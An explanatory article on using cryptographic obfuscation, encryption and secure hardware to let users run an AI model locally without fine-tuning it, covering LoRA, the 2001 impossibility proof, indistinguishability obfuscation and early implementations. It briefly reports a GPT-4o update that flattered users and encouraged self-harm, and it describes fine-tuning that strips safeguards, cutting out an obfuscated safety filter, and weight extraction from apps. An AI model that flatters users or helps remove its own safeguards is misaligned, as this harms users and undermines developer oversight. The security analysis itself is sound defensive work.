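# Can cryptographic obfuscation let an AI model be run locally but not fine-tuned?

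## What it would mean to run a model without being able to change it

Cryptographic obfuscation rewrites a program so that its inner workings are hidden but it still computes the same function. AI developers now mostly either keep a model on their own servers and answer requests, or publish it for anyone to download, run and retrain. Obfuscation might give them a third option, in which users run the model on their own machines but cannot change what it does. Encryption, secure hardware and unusual training methods aim at all or part of the same result. All of these approaches are difficult because running a model requires almost the same ingredients as changing it.

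### Weights, gradients and fine-tuning

Today's AI models are neural networks, programs that mostly multiply and add. The weights are the numbers a network multiplies by, and training sets their values. The architecture, which takes far less space to write down than the weights, specifies which weight multiplies what and in which order. Together, the weights and architecture determine what the model computes.

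Inference is running a trained model on an input. A toy network with four weights, used as a mail filter, shows how this works. It counts the links and exclamation marks in a message, so one link and two exclamation marks give the input (1, 2). The weights form a table with the rows (1, 1) and (2, 0). The top row gives the "ordinary" score, 1×1 + 1×2 = 3, and the bottom row gives the "spam" score, 2×1 + 0×2 = 2. The filter picks the higher score, so it classifies the message as ordinary.

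Now suppose the message was spam and the owner wants the scores to be 2 and 3. The first score is too high by 1 and the second too low by 1, so a common measure of the error, half the sum of the squared differences, equals 1. The gradient measures how fast this error grows as each weight increases. In this network, the gradient for each weight is the score minus its target, times the input that the weight multiplies, which gives the rows (1, 2) and (−1, −2). A training step moves every weight slightly against its gradient. With a step size of 0.2, the weights become (0.8, 0.6) and (2.2, 0.4), the scores become exactly 2 and 3, and the filter now classifies the message as spam.

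That step was fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model that changes its weights, and so its behaviour. Real fine-tuning takes many steps on many examples, but it is far cheaper than training a model from scratch. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) estimates that fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. In a network with many layers, the gradient calculation runs backwards through the weights of the later layers, so anyone who holds the weights in order to run the model already has what they need to compute gradients.

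Fine-tuning can leave the original weights unchanged. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), short for low-rank adaptation, froze a layer's weights W₀ and trained two small tables of numbers, B and A, so that the layer's output on an input x became W₀x + BAx. B is tall and thin, and A is short and wide. Their product has the same shape as W₀ but comes from far fewer numbers. The change to the mail filter also had this form, since its rows, (−0.2, −0.4) and (0.2, 0.4), are the column B = (−0.2, 0.2) times the row A = (1, 2).

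With only four weights, an add-on saves nothing. In GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, one table can measure 12,288 by 12,288, or about 151 million entries, while the thinnest add-on needs only 24,576. Hu and colleagues found that add-ons of thickness one or two could be enough. With a thickness of four, they cut the file stored for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. The user can also merge the add-on into the weights, so the model runs no slower. *BaLoRA* (2026) still starts from the same formula. If users can reach the signals passing between layers, they can modify the model with an add-on even when a lock stops them from overwriting the original weights.

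### Between the server and the download

Someone with black-box access to a model can only submit inputs and see outputs. Commercial developers usually sell this access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's servers. Someone with white-box access has the whole model and can inspect and alter every part of it. Publishing a model's weights gives everyone white-box access.

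Publishing a model's weights is also permanent. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do the same for gpt-oss-120b, whose weights it published later that year. Casper and colleagues put that model's downloads at over 3 million a month. A developer running a model on a server can also add filters and monitor for misuse, whereas a user with a downloaded copy can switch the filters off.

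In a run-only release, the arrangement between these two, a user can run a model on their own machine but cannot usefully modify it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can touch to models published along with their data and code, and a run-only release is not among them. One of the seven is roughly the reverse, since some APIs let customers fine-tune a model they never possess. Casper and colleagues discuss halfway arrangements, such as splitting a model's layers between the user's device and a server, but treat them as stages on the way to full publication. They also note that the user of a split model cannot run all of it independently.

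### Three goals that come apart

A developer who wants a model that others "cannot usefully modify" may want to keep the weights secret, to stop changes to the artifact it released, or to stop anyone from obtaining a changed version of the model by any route. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng et al., 2026), a survey of AI on phones, separates secrecy from integrity because a loss of secrecy lets others reuse the model, while a loss of integrity means the device runs a model that an attacker has altered.

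Apple's devices come close to providing integrity without secrecy. In *Harvesting Apple's Orchard*, Agyemang, Asante and colleagues (2026) collected 1,137 model files from Apple's operating systems and found readable, unencrypted weights in 368 of them. Models that ship as part of the operating system sit on a signed and sealed part of the disk, which is read-only in normal use and checked each time the device starts. This protects the phone's owner against an altered model, but it doesn't stop anyone from copying the readable weights and retraining them on another computer. The seal also has limits. On a jailbroken virtual test device (one freed of Apple's restrictions), Agyemang and colleagues changed 16 bytes of one weight file and flipped the model's answer on seven of eight test inputs.

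Commercial services commonly let customers change a model's behaviour while keeping its weights secret. Thinking Machines, an American AI company, sells a fine-tuning service called Tinker. As the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains, a provider can host the weights without releasing them while customers fine-tune with their own data and training loops. The original model stays intact, but the customer can use the fine-tuned version. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) uses this to argue against restricting downloads, because the risk from fine-tuning extends to any model whose provider offers it.

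Even if a developer refuses to offer fine-tuning, keeps the weights secret and seals the artifact perfectly, users can still create a changed model by training another model on the original's answers. This is called distillation. Two queries are enough to copy the mail filter, because the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) return the two columns of its table, which contain all four weights. Large networks are much harder to copy, but *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) warns that even a safeguarded model's outputs may be used as training data to draw out harmful capabilities.

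A user who cannot modify one model can also switch to another and modify that. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the best downloadable models only several months behind the best closed ones. Cryptography can try to keep a model's weights secret or prevent changes to it, but whether people can get a modified model elsewhere depends partly on factors outside the protected model. A run-only release would therefore probably delay access to a similarly capable modified model more than prevent it.

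### Why encrypting the file is not enough

Encrypting the weights protects well against thieves who steal the file, but not against the authorised user, who is the person a run-only release has to restrain. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a file format that encrypts the weights, so a copied file is useless on its own. An authorised user's machine decrypts the weights and runs the model. An ordinary processor can only compute with numbers it has in decrypted form. To work out 2×1 + 0×2, for example, it needs the 2 and the 0. The decrypted weights therefore have to sit in memory while the model runs, and the authorised user, who controls the machine, can read them there.

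*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) measured how much this matters in practice. The researchers examined 46,753 popular Android apps and found 1,468 that ran machine learning on the phone. Of these, 41% did not protect their models. Using techniques they describe as unsophisticated, the researchers recovered models from 66% of the apps that did, including apps from some vendors that had encrypted their files several times. The figures are old and the models were small, but the weakness does not depend on either, and *TZ-LLM* (2025) raises it again for language models on phones.

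A real solution has to keep the machine's owner from getting weights they can easily fine-tune. It could compute with the weights while they are still hidden, keep them in memory the owner cannot read, or hand over readable weights that are of little use for further training.

### Who wants it, and who would lose

Developers worried about misuse have the clearest motive to block fine-tuning, since people have already fine-tuned thousands of published text models to disable their safeguards. Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues at Apple (2026) write in *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* that sharing weights helps adoption and research, but that the worry about unauthorised changes may outweigh the benefits in some cases.

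Sellers care more about secrecy. Sun and colleagues describe firms that license face-recognition models to app makers. They estimate that one leaked model can cost those involved millions of dollars. *CryptoTensors* also describes organisations that have fine-tuned an open model for a specialised field but cannot publish the result for privacy, commercial or regulatory reasons.

Customers want to keep their data on site. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* advertises a version of Gemini that runs on customers' own premises and protects both the weights and the customer's prompts while they are in use. Phone users also get faster answers and a model that works offline. These customers gain little from the lock itself, but accept it so that they can run the model locally.

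Other users could not fine-tune a run-only model for minority languages, legal drafting or medical notes, as people do with published models, and researchers could not study its internals. Thinking Machines argues that researchers know how shallow models' trained refusals are only because they could study open weights directly.

Auditors disagree about how much access they need. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that access to weights and internal signals permits stronger attacks, better interpretation and fine-tuning tests, none of which an auditor can match with queries alone. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum an auditor should have, and defends it because the results are faithful to how the system would behave in practice. A run-only copy would provide that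 minimum, perhaps better than a server does, because the developer could not watch the tests or quietly swap the model. Auditors would need a separate arrangement for deeper work. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, suggest sandboxes in which researchers experiment on a model without receiving the raw weights.

The developer also gives up some control, because copies that run without contacting a server are hard to recall, patch or monitor. Blocking fine-tuning does not prevent harm that the unmodified model can already do.

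### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) is the best-known attempt to place the question in a wider framework. It defines structured access as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, with two kinds of control. "Use controls" govern who may use the system and for what. "Modification and reproduction controls" stop the user from escaping those rules by altering the system or building another one like it.

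This depends on a distinction between a model as information and a model as a tool. People can inspect and copy a file of weights, and with the right computer they can also use it to do useful work. Structured access lets people use the tool but withholds the information needed to recreate it. Shevlane argues that leaving out only some of the information doesn't work, citing DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot prone to offensive replies. Microsoft published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either could not run it at all or found substitute code online, which gave them full access to the model.

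A run-only release tries to let people use a model as a tool on their own machines while withholding the information they would need to change it. Shevlane allowed for this kind of release and listed three published methods. One distils the model into a smaller, simpler network that responds poorly to fine-tuning. Another adds weights that don't affect performance unless someone modifies them, in which case performance collapses. The third trains the model to work well only with a secret key.

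He still called local deployment "an uphill struggle" and preferred the cloud, where a provider can monitor use, revoke access, and let customers fine-tune remotely after vetting the change. Local protection mattered to him mainly where the cloud is unavailable, as in self-driving cars that cannot rely on a connection. Casper and colleagues are hardly more hopeful in their 2026 survey. They expect that tying models to particular hardware, or releasing them in encrypted form, could help only in niche applications. These judgements concern existing methods, and a better method could overturn them.

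### Four questions for every method

Claims that a method is "secure" are easy to misread unless they specify three things. The first is what the method guarantees, which could be secret weights, an artifact that can't be altered, or some obstacle to getting a changed model. The second is the adversary, since a protection that stops a casual user may fail against a laboratory with money and equipment. The third is what the guarantee assumes, whether that is the hardness of a mathematical problem, the honesty of a chip maker, or the attacker's lack of training data.

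*LoREnc* (2026), which describes a scheme for protecting models and LoRA add-ons on users' devices, states its claims and assumptions unusually clearly. The scheme offers practical resistance, and the paper disclaims any formal cryptographic guarantee. The adversary has the encrypted files and tries to restore the model with machine-learning methods, including limited fine-tuning. The scheme assumes that the keys stay safe in protected hardware, so it does not cover leaked keys or physical attacks on the chip.

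The remaining question is how much overhead the protection adds, in time, memory or storage, compared with running the unprotected model. Even a method with a flawless proof is useless for a run-only release if each answer takes a year.

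## The 2001 proof that no obfuscator can hide every program

A run-only release would be easiest to defend if having the program gave users nothing beyond the ability to query it. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, defined this property precisely and proved that no general-purpose obfuscator can guarantee it. They first presented the proof in 2001, when programmers already scrambled code with ad hoc tricks but there was little theory of what scrambling could achieve.

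### Virtual black-box obfuscation

The definition is simplest for circuits, which are programs laid out as a fixed network of AND, OR and NOT gates, with inputs of one fixed length. Computer arithmetic reduces to such gates, so a neural network with a fixed input size is also a circuit, if a huge one. An obfuscator O turns a circuit C into another circuit, O(C). Virtual black-box obfuscation, or VBB, requires three things:

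- O(C) gives the same output as C on every input.
- O(C) is at most polynomially larger than C, meaning that its size stays below some fixed power of C's size.
- For every efficient attacker A there is an efficient simulator S such that, for every circuit C, |Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C(1^|C|) = 1]| ≤ α(|C|).

In the last condition, A reads the obfuscated circuit and outputs one bit, its guess at the answer to a yes-or-no question about the original, such as whether the first weight is positive. S^C means that the simulator has only black-box access to C, and 1^|C| gives it C's size. The function α is negligible, meaning it shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial. Someone with black-box access can therefore answer such a question correctly almost as often as someone who has the obfuscated circuit.

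Barak and colleagues deliberately limited the attacker's output to one bit. An attacker that could output anything could output the obfuscated program itself. A simulator usually cannot write a working copy of a program from a limited number of queries, so that version of the definition fails immediately. Impossibility under the one-bit definition is harder to prove and is a stronger result.

### The lockbox and the tester

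The proof uses the fact that a program, unlike a black box, is a text that other programs can take as input.

The proof uses two random secrets, α and β, each k bits long (this α is unrelated to the negligible function above). The first program, a kind of lockbox, returns β if its input is α and zeros otherwise. With three-digit secrets, say α = 417 and β = 902, the lockbox returns 902 on the input 417 and 000 on the other 999 inputs. Someone who can only query it needs about 500 tries on average to find α. With 128-bit secrets there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and any realistic number of queries will almost certainly return only zeros.

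The second program is a tester that takes the text of any program P, runs P on α, and outputs 1 if the result is β and 0 otherwise.

An attacker who has obfuscated versions of both programs can feed the text of the lockbox into the tester, which outputs 1, without understanding either program. This works no matter how well the obfuscator scrambled the two texts, because it had to preserve what the programs compute.

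If we replace the lockbox with a dummy that always returns zeros, the same attack gives 0 unless β happens to be all zeros, which has a 1 in 2^k chance. An attacker with the texts can therefore tell a lockbox from a dummy. A simulator with black-box access cannot, because it would have to guess α or submit to the tester a program that happens to turn α into β, and either would take a lucky guess among 2^k possibilities. This difference contradicts the VBB condition.

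So far the attack needs two programs, but they are easy to combine into a single program F with an extra input bit that selects the lockbox when it is 0 and the tester when it is 1. The attacker fixes this bit in the obfuscated F at 0 to get an obfuscated lockbox and at 1 to get an obfuscated tester, then feeds the first into the second. Jain, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The Pseudorandom Oracle Model and Ideal Obfuscation*, call such programs "self-eating".

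### Making it work for circuits

Circuits pose a problem because their inputs have a fixed length. Each half of the obfuscated circuit is about as large as the whole, so the lockbox half is too big for the tester's input.

Barak and colleagues got around this with a tester that never takes in the whole lockbox. Their new tester contains a hidden encryption key and performs three functions:

- It outputs encryptions of the bits of α.
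- Given two encrypted bits and a logical operation, it returns an encryption of the result.
- Given k encrypted bits, it outputs α if they decrypt to β.

The attacker works through the obfuscated lockbox's list of gates one at a time. If the first gate is an AND of the first two input bits, the attacker submits the encryptions of α's first two bits together with the operation AND. At the end the attacker has an encryption of β, without having read any of the bits, and exchanges it for α. Running the lockbox on α then shows whether it is real or a dummy. Someone with only black-box access has no list of gates and sees only encryptions, which reveal nothing.

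The encryption requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Most cryptography already assumes that they exist. An efficient obfuscator could be used to build a one-way function, so the proof that efficient VBB obfuscators for all circuits are impossible doesn't depend on any unproven assumption.

The paper goes further by constructing programs whose entire source code anyone can rebuild from any program that computes the same function. But a user who can only query such a program cannot distinguish even one particular bit of that code from a coin toss. An obfuscator cannot hide these programs even if it has unlimited computing time or is allowed a negligible chance of a mistake on any given input.

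### Does this apply to a trained network?

The theorem rules out an obfuscator that works for every program, but it may still be possible to obfuscate some programs. Barak and colleagues describe their counterexample as "somewhat contrived".

Some simple programs can be hidden. One is a password checker, which outputs 1 on a single input p and 0 on everything else. *On Best-Possible Obfuscation* (Goldwasser and Rothblum, 2007) describes how to hide it with a hash function R, which turns any input into a scrambled value. The obfuscated checker stores R(p) instead of p, and on an input x it tests whether R(x) equals R(p). If R behaves like a random function, an attacker who sees R(p) can do no better than guess passwords, which black-box access already allows. Other constructions hide the checker without treating the hash function as random.

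Restricting the obfuscator to low-complexity programs does not necessarily avoid the problem. Barak and colleagues showed that, if factoring certain large numbers is hard, some unobfuscatable programs are threshold circuits with a constant number of layers. A threshold gate outputs 1 when enough of its inputs are 1, as a simple artificial neuron does. So a VBB obfuscator that works on every shallow neural network is probably impossible too.

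But a developer only needs to obfuscate one particular network, or networks produced by ordinary training. The 2001 attack requires a program that contains a lockbox and a tester with a hidden key, and nobody trains a language model to contain those. Ruling out this attack doesn't prove security, however. Jain, Lin and colleagues divide programs into those for which VBB is possible, those for which it is impossible, and a region between them labelled "mystery", where a large trained network currently belongs.

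In *On the Impossibility of Obfuscation with Auxiliary Input* (2005), Goldwasser and Kalai considered a stricter definition of obfuscation, which requires security even against attackers who have information besides the obfuscated program. They concluded that most programs of interest are unlikely to be obfuscatable under this definition. Attackers of AI models would often have such information, for instance an earlier version of the model or part of its training data.

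### When there is nothing left to hide

VBB protects only what queries do not already reveal. If an efficient algorithm can learn a function exactly from queries, the program it outputs is a valid VBB obfuscation of that function. Two queries are enough to copy the mail filter from the previous section, so a developer could publish its table of weights and satisfy the definition without protecting anything.

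For a large network, the value of VBB would depend on how much of the model people can reconstruct from its answers. The definition also counts any polynomial running time as efficient, while a run-only release matters because fine-tuning takes so much less computation than training from scratch. A proof that an attack is no easier with the program than with queries would offer limited reassurance if having the program could still make the attack a million times faster.

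### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Having ruled out VBB in general, Barak and colleagues suggested a weaker goal that their proof does not rule out. An indistinguishability obfuscator, or iO, also has to preserve the function and keep the size polynomial. Its security condition concerns pairs of circuits. For any two circuits C₁ and C₂ that have the same size k and compute the same function, and for any efficient attacker A,

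|Pr[A(O(C₁)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(C₂)) = 1]| ≤ α(k).

Jain, Mathialagan and colleagues' *Pseudorandom Obfuscation and Applications* gives the example of (x + y)(x − y) and x² − y². Each formula takes three operations. The first adds, subtracts and then multiplies, while the second multiplies twice and then subtracts. For x = 5 and y = 3, the first computes 8 × 2 and the second 25 − 9, and both give 16. After obfuscation, an attacker should not be able to tell which formula the programmer wrote, but may well find out that the program computes a difference of squares, since iO does not have to hide that.

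A LoRA add-on can be kept separate from a model or merged into its weights, which gives a similar pair of programs that compute the same function if the arithmetic is exact. If the smaller program is padded to the size of the larger, iO would hide which one the developer obfuscated, but it might still reveal the merged weights.

Barak and colleagues showed how little the definition requires by describing a very slow obfuscator that meets it. Given a circuit C, the obfuscator lists all circuits of the same size in a fixed order and outputs the first one that computes the same function as C. Equivalent circuits of the same size always produce the same output, so the output doesn't reveal which of them was the input. But the output is an ordinary, readable circuit, and Goldwasser and Rothblum point out that for some functions this reveals a great deal.

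This weakness is also why the 2001 proof does not rule out iO. Every version of the paper's unobfuscatable programs reveals the source code, so an iO version that reveals it too does not violate iO's guarantee. Efficient iO now exists in theory, under well-studied assumptions, though how much computation it needs in practice is a separate question.

### The best possible obfuscation

The definition above doesn't make very clear what iO hides. Goldwasser and Rothblum concluded that it hides as much as any obfuscation could.

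They called an obfuscator O best-possible if, for any two circuits C₁ and C₂ with the same size and function, whatever an efficient attacker L can extract from O(C₁), some efficient simulator S can extract from C₂, even if C₂ has not been obfuscated. So if O(C₁) leaks something, every circuit with the same size and function as C₁ leaks it too.

To prove that efficient iO achieves this, let S obfuscate C₂ and run L on the result. L then receives O(C₂) instead of O(C₁). Because O is an indistinguishability obfuscator, L cannot distinguish the two, and its output is practically the same. The obfuscator has to be efficient because S runs it. The converse also holds, because if O(C₁) and O(C₂) are both indistinguishable from the output of the same simulator, they are indistinguishable from each other.

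Barak and colleagues had already analysed how padding a program can satisfy the size condition. Suppose another obfuscation method would hide a network extremely well but make it ten times larger. The developer can pad the original network with idle gates to that size and then apply iO. The result hides the network at least as well as the other method would have, even if nobody knows what that method is. In particular, if a VBB obfuscation of a trained network exists, iO with enough padding hides the network as well.

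If every version of a program leaks badly, though, the best possible one does too. Goldwasser and Rothblum give an example using ordered binary decision diagrams, a kind of flowchart that reads the bits of its input in order. Each function has a unique smallest diagram, which is easy to compute from any other diagram of that function, so publishing the smallest one is the best possible obfuscation among diagrams. But if the function is a password checker, anyone can read the password off the smallest diagram. An obfuscator that can output a different kind of program can hide the password, so how much the best possible obfuscation hides depends a lot on which kinds of program are allowed.

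### Can someone change a program they cannot read?

Hiding the weights would rule out the usual gradient calculation, but an attacker might still change the program without understanding it.

VBB doesn't rule out modifying an obfuscated program. *Non-Malleable Obfuscation* (Canetti and Varia, 2009) traces this gap to the definition's use of attackers who output only one bit, which limits what an attacker can learn but ignores attackers who output a new program. The paper gives the example of a login program for a computer shared by Alice, Bob and Charles. The administrator obfuscates three password checkers and joins them together, which is known to preserve VBB. Alice can't read Bob's password, but she can see where each checker begins and ends, so she can disable one that isn't hers, with an even chance that it is Bob's. An AI model shipped with a separately obfuscated safety filter could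 have the same weakness.

Canetti and Varia proposed a stronger condition, under which an attacker can create only programs that they could also have created with black-box access. They achieved it for programs that check one or a few passwords, which are far simpler than neural networks. Even this condition lets an attacker wrap the original in a new program. For example, Alice could write a login program that requires everyone to type "Alice is great" before their password, removes the phrase, and passes the rest to the original. No obfuscator can prevent that, because she uses the original as intended.

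At most, someone can detect the change afterwards. Canetti and Varia developed a second condition for this, which relies on a public check. *Studies in program obfuscation*, an MIT thesis, compares the two conditions to tamper-proof and tamper-evident hardware. Detection is useful when someone else will inspect the program, but in a run-only release, the person changing the model is often the one who wants to use it and has no reason to run the check.

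*COA-Secure Obfuscation and Applications* (Canetti, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2022) notes that iO also does not appear to stop an attacker from turning an obfuscated program that depends on a secret key k into one that uses k + 1, without ever learning k. This is a gap in iO's guarantee, and nobody has carried out such an attack on a model. Still, shifting hidden numbers by a chosen amount is close to what fine-tuning does to weights. The paper's remedy, built from a particularly strong form of iO, again makes altered programs detectable but does not prevent the alteration.

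Goldwasser and Rothblum's result also applies to modification, because their attacker can output anything, including a modified program. Suppose a network has a version, no larger than the padded original, that no efficient attacker can fine-tune. Then no efficient attacker can fine-tune the iO version either. If one could, the same attack would work on an obfuscation of the resistant version, and anyone holding the resistant version could obfuscate it themselves and then run the attack. So iO is also the best possible protection against fine-tuning, in the same relative sense, but none of these papers shows that a trained network has a resistant version.

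### Ideal obfuscation and the pseudorandom oracle model

In 2023, Jain, Lin and colleagues returned to the stronger goal and showed that ideal obfuscation is possible in an idealised setting. Ideal obfuscation requires a single simulator with black-box access to C to produce a complete fake of the obfuscated program that no efficient attacker can tell from the real one. In the ordinary setting this is impossible for any function that can't be learned from queries, because the fake would have to compute the same function as C.

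Cryptographers often analyse hash functions in the random oracle model, in which everyone can query a perfectly random function but nobody has its code. Ideal obfuscation is impossible in this model too. The pseudorandom oracle model extends this model by letting a user pick a secret key k for a pseudorandom function F, whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. An oracle converts k into a public handle h, and anyone with h can query the oracle for F(k, x). The user who picked k can place the code of F, with k inside it, in other programs.

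This construction also needs functional encryption, in which a key for a function f turns an encryption of x into f(x) and reveals nothing else about x. The construction uses a tree that branches once for each bit of the input, so each path to the bottom spells out one input. The obfuscated program contains an encryption of C at the top of the tree and a key for moving down it. Each use of the key produces encryptions for the next two branches or, at the bottom, C(x). A value of F masks every result, and the user has to query the oracle to remove the mask. In the security proof, the simulator controls the oracle. It can see which path the user is following, query the black box for C(x), and choose the oracle's last reply so that the user gets C(x).

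The 2001 attack fails in this model because the original program cannot call the oracle, which its obfuscated version needs. A tester inside the original program therefore cannot run the obfuscated lockbox. In practice, a real hash function would replace the oracle, and Jain, Lin and colleagues suggest the standard function SHA-3 with the key placed before the input. But SHA-3's code is public, so a self-eating program could include it, and the attack would work again. The version with a real hash function must therefore fail for some contrived programs, but the hope is that it works for natural ones.

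Jain, Lin and colleagues argue that this is no "crazier" than the trust cryptographers already place in ideal hash functions, known as random oracles. Random oracles have the same kind of flaw, since some contrived schemes are secure in the model but insecure with every real hash function. Widely used protocols rely on random oracles anyway. Idealised proofs of VBB also existed before 2023. *On Obfuscation with Random Oracles* (2015) describes some in which an ideal oracle handles the algebra of an early iO candidate, and others in which a black box represents impenetrable hardware.

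Ideal obfuscation would protect against fine-tuning better than VBB or iO. If a simulator can fake the entire program using only queries, having the program gives an attacker no new way to build a modified one. The attacker could still wrap the program or distill it. Jain, Lin and colleagues list machine learning models among the natural uses, although the danger they mention is that a model's parameters could leak its training data. A developer who relied on their result to prevent fine-tuning would be assuming that a real hash function can adequately replace the oracle, and that a trained network is not one of the programs for which this replacement fails.

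## Building indistinguishability obfuscation: from the first candidate to Diamond iO

For twelve years after Barak and colleagues proposed indistinguishability obfuscation, nobody had a plausible way to do it efficiently. Sanjam Garg, Craig Gentry and colleagues published the first candidate in 2013. Later constructions have firmer foundations or run faster, but not yet both, and the working code described below has handled only tiny programs.

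### A large encrypted program and a small obfuscated one

In the 2013 design, the developer encrypts the program with fully homomorphic encryption (FHE), which allows any computation on encrypted data but leaves the result encrypted until someone decrypts it with the key. The user runs the encrypted program on an input of their choice and gets an encrypted answer. The developer puts the key in a second, much smaller program, which is the only one they have to obfuscate.

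The small program can't decrypt everything it receives, because the user also holds the encrypted version of the original program and could submit that. The user must therefore attach a short proof that the encrypted answer came from running the encrypted program on an ordinary input, and the small program decrypts the answer only if the proof is valid.

This keeps the computationally heavy part small however large the original program is. *MachinaIO*, a project proposal by Sora Suegami and Enrico Bottazzi for the Ethereum Foundation, adds that an obfuscator needs to be efficient at only this one job, and that faster FHE and proof systems would also speed up the whole design.

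### Hiding a program in a chain of matrices

An obfuscator of the 2013 type turns the small program into a chain of matrices (tables of numbers). Apon, Huang and colleagues, in *Implementing Cryptographic Program Obfuscation*, illustrate this with a single AND gate. Each of the gate's two input bits has two 4-by-4 matrices, one for 0 and one for 1. The user picks the matrix that matches each bit and multiplies the two. The top right entry of the product is 1 if both bits are 1, and 0 otherwise.

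Anyone could read the program off these matrices, so the obfuscator first scrambles them. It multiplies neighbouring matrices by a random matrix R and its inverse, so that B₁ becomes B₁R⁻¹ and B₂ becomes RB₂. The product is still B₁B₂, but only if the user multiplies them in the right order.

Users could still cheat if the program reads the same input bit twice. They could pick the 0 matrix at the first reading and the 1 matrix at the second, and so compute something the original program never does. To prevent this, the obfuscator encrypts every matrix entry with a graded encoding scheme. The scheme lets users add and multiply the encrypted numbers, each of which carries a set of labels. Users can multiply two numbers only if the numbers' sets don't overlap, and they can test whether a result is zero only if it has the full set.

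For a bit that the program reads twice, the full set could be {1, 2, 3}. The two 0 matrices carry {1, 2} and {3}, and the two 1 matrices carry {1} and {2, 3}. A user who picks 0 both times or 1 both times ends up with the full set. If they pick 0 and then 1, both sets contain the label 2, so they can't multiply the matrices. If they pick 1 and then 0, they get {1, 3}, which is missing 2, so the zero test doesn't work.

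All of this depends on the graded encodings being secure. In *Lattice-Based Post-quantum iO from Circular Security with Random Opening Assumption*, Hsieh, Jain and Lin (2025) call the 2013 candidate heuristic and say the security of approaches like this one is still poorly understood because nobody has reduced it to a simple hard problem.

### The first implementation

In 2014 Apon and colleagues built the first working obfuscator of this kind and tested it on password checkers. They used 32 of the 64 processor cores on a machine with a terabyte of memory.

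| Password length | Time to obfuscate | Time to check one input | File size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 17 minutes | 58 seconds | 1.75 GB |
| 12 bits | 81 minutes | 3.6 minutes | 9.07 GB |
| 16 bits | 6.5 hours | 11 minutes | 31.1 GB |

The largest checker contained just 15 AND gates. The paper's conclusion gives longer times for it, about 9 hours to obfuscate and 3.3 hours to check an input, apparently from an earlier version of the code.

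Even these figures make the method look more practical than it is. Apon and colleagues chose settings that should require an attacker to take about 2⁵² steps, while cryptographers normally aim for at least 2¹⁰⁰. They also implemented only the matrix part of the design, without the FHE part that would allow larger programs. Each obfuscated formula gives one output bit, so a program with 17 output bits would need 17 obfuscated formulas.

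Apon and colleagues also published an obfuscated 14-bit checker and challenged others to find the password. Daniel J. Bernstein and three colleagues found it in about 17.5 minutes on a cluster of 22 machines by making the checker run much faster and trying all 16,384 possible inputs. Black-box access allows the same search, so this didn't break the encryption, but obfuscation can hide almost nothing about a program with so few inputs.

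### Well-studied assumptions

In 2021 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai published the first iO construction with a security proof based on well-studied assumptions. Their original version needed four, and later work reduced these to three, which Hsieh and colleagues list:

- The first concerns bilinear maps, which hide numbers as exponents. Someone who has gᵃ and gᵇ can't work out a or b, but can use the map once to get the product ab, still hidden. The assumption is that certain sums of hidden numbers look random.
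- The second, learning parity with noise, is that nobody can efficiently solve a large system of linear equations if a small share of the answers is wrong.
- The third is that a simple generator can stretch a short random string into a longer one that still looks random, even though each output bit depends on only a few input bits. A variant of the second assumption can replace it.

Such a proof means that anyone who breaks the obfuscation also breaks at least one of these assumptions, which cryptographers have tried to break for years.

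A quantum computer would break the first one. Finding a hidden exponent is easy with small numbers. If 3 to some secret power leaves a remainder of 6 when divided by 7, the power could be 3, since 27 = 3×7 + 6. With numbers hundreds of digits long, ordinary computers have no known efficient method, but a large quantum computer could use Shor's algorithm, published in 1994. Jain, Lin and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in a later paper. It matters for a run-only release because people could keep a copy of the published file and break the obfuscation once they have a suitable quantum computer, although by then the model may be too old to be worth the trouble.

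Running time is a more immediate problem. In *Obfuscation*, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) estimates that it grows faster than λ¹⁰ for schemes with proofs of this kind, where an attacker needs about 2^λ steps to break the scheme. For λ = 100, that factor alone is 10²⁰ steps, which would take a computer performing a billion steps a second about 3,000 years. The full calculation takes longer still, and Buterin's follow-up post, *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026), puts the total at more than the lifetime of the universe.

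The heavy computation comes from nesting several kinds of encryption. The usual route to iO starts from functional encryption, in which each key reveals only the result of one function. The obfuscated program builds an encryption of the user's input bit by bit. For every bit, it runs the whole encryption procedure inside a decryption, and each of these procedures already contains other layers of encryption.

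### Lattices and leaky hints

Researchers hope to avoid the quantum problem with lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Lattice cryptography relies mostly on learning with errors (LWE), the problem of finding secret numbers from equations whose answers are slightly off. If the secret numbers are x = 3 and y = 5, then 2x + 7y is 41, but the equation might be given as 2x + 7y = 42. Two exact equations are normally enough to find two secret numbers. With hundreds of secret numbers, small errors in every answer, and arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, nobody knows an efficient way to find the secret, even with a quantum computer.

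A claimed attack in 2026 showed how much depends on this. According to the notes to Security Cryptography Whatever's *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert*, the claim concerned the dihedral coset problem, a quantum problem closely related to lattices, and caused alarm for about a week. The notes now link to a paper that appears to refute the claim.

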